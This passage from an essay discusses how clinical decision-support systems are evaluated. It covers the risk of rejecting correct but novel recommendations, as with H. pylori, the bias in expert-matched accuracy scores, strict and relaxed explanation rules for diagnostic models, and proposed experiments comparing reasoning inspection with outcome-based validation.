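Checking a recommendation against accepted knowledge can also lead to rejecting it for being ahead of that knowledge. In the early 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach and duodenal ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, was a major cause. Suppose a decision-support system had recommended antibiotics for an ulcer in 1984. A program that checked the recommendation against textbooks would have marked it as contradicted or not found, and a panel of specialists would probably have rejected it too.

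Measuring outcomes settled the question. In a trial Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacterium after treatment, but in 21% of those who had cleared it.

Most recommendations that contradict a guideline are wrong. If 49 out of 50 are mistakes, a checker that rejects all 50 is right 98% of the time, but it also rejects the one new discovery. A hospital should still not act on an untested idea just because it might be the exception. But "current evidence does not support this" is a more accurate verdict than "this is false", and it keeps open the possibility of studying the idea.

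Performance figures can have the same bias. If researchers define a correct answer as one that matches the experts' answer, a system that recommended antibiotics in 1984 would lose marks for accuracy as well as for reasoning. Only figures based on patient outcomes avoid this bias.

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, encounter a version of the problem in a formal test for simple diagnostic models. They look for abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of a patient's features that guarantee the model's output whatever the other features are. Under their strict rule, if a patient has features that doctors consider sufficient for a diagnosis, the model passes only if every explanation for its diagnosis includes those features.

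Suppose doctors diagnose pancreatitis from typical pain and a high lipase. A program does the same, but also reports pancreatitis whenever a new blood marker is high. For a patient with all three findings, there are two explanations:

- typical pain and high lipase;
- the high marker alone.

The program fails the strict rule because the marker is enough for its diagnosis without the accepted findings. Sonna and Grastien therefore propose a relaxed rule, which requires only one explanation with the accepted features. The program passes this rule, but it would also pass if the marker were an accident of the data, for instance because the hospital ordered that test only when doctors already suspected pancreatitis. Neither rule covers a patient with a high marker and no other findings, whom a new hypothesis would help most. To learn whether the marker is a discovery or an accident, researchers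 would have to measure it in new patients and see who has the disease.

### What would count against each side

People who rely on performance should change their minds if inspecting a system's reasons predicts failures that validation missed. Researchers could test this on systems that have already passed external validation. Inspectors would study each system's reasons and record which groups of patients they expect it to fail. Statisticians would do the same using only the validation data. If the system then made many more errors in the groups the inspectors chose than in those the statisticians chose, performance testing would have missed something important. Inspecting the asthma rule led to one such prediction, but nobody knows how many equally worrying rules turned out to be harmless.

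If faulty reasoning did not predict wrong recommendations, people who favor checking the reasoning should change their minds. To test this, clinicians could grade 1,000 rationales without knowing the outcomes. If 8% of the recommendations with faulty reasoning were wrong, and so were 8% of the rest, the grades would be useless for finding errors. The test would have to include rare kinds of patients and a hospital where the system had not been used before, because reasoning is supposed to matter most in those cases.

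That result would not refute the argument from contestability, which is partly about what doctors owe their patients. But the argument also includes the claim that reasons help people contest advice, which a trial could test. Researchers could give some patients and clinicians the system's reasons and others only its track record for similar patients. If both groups overturned the same share of wrong recommendations, and the group given only the track record overturned no more of the right ones, the reasons would not have helped people contest the advice.
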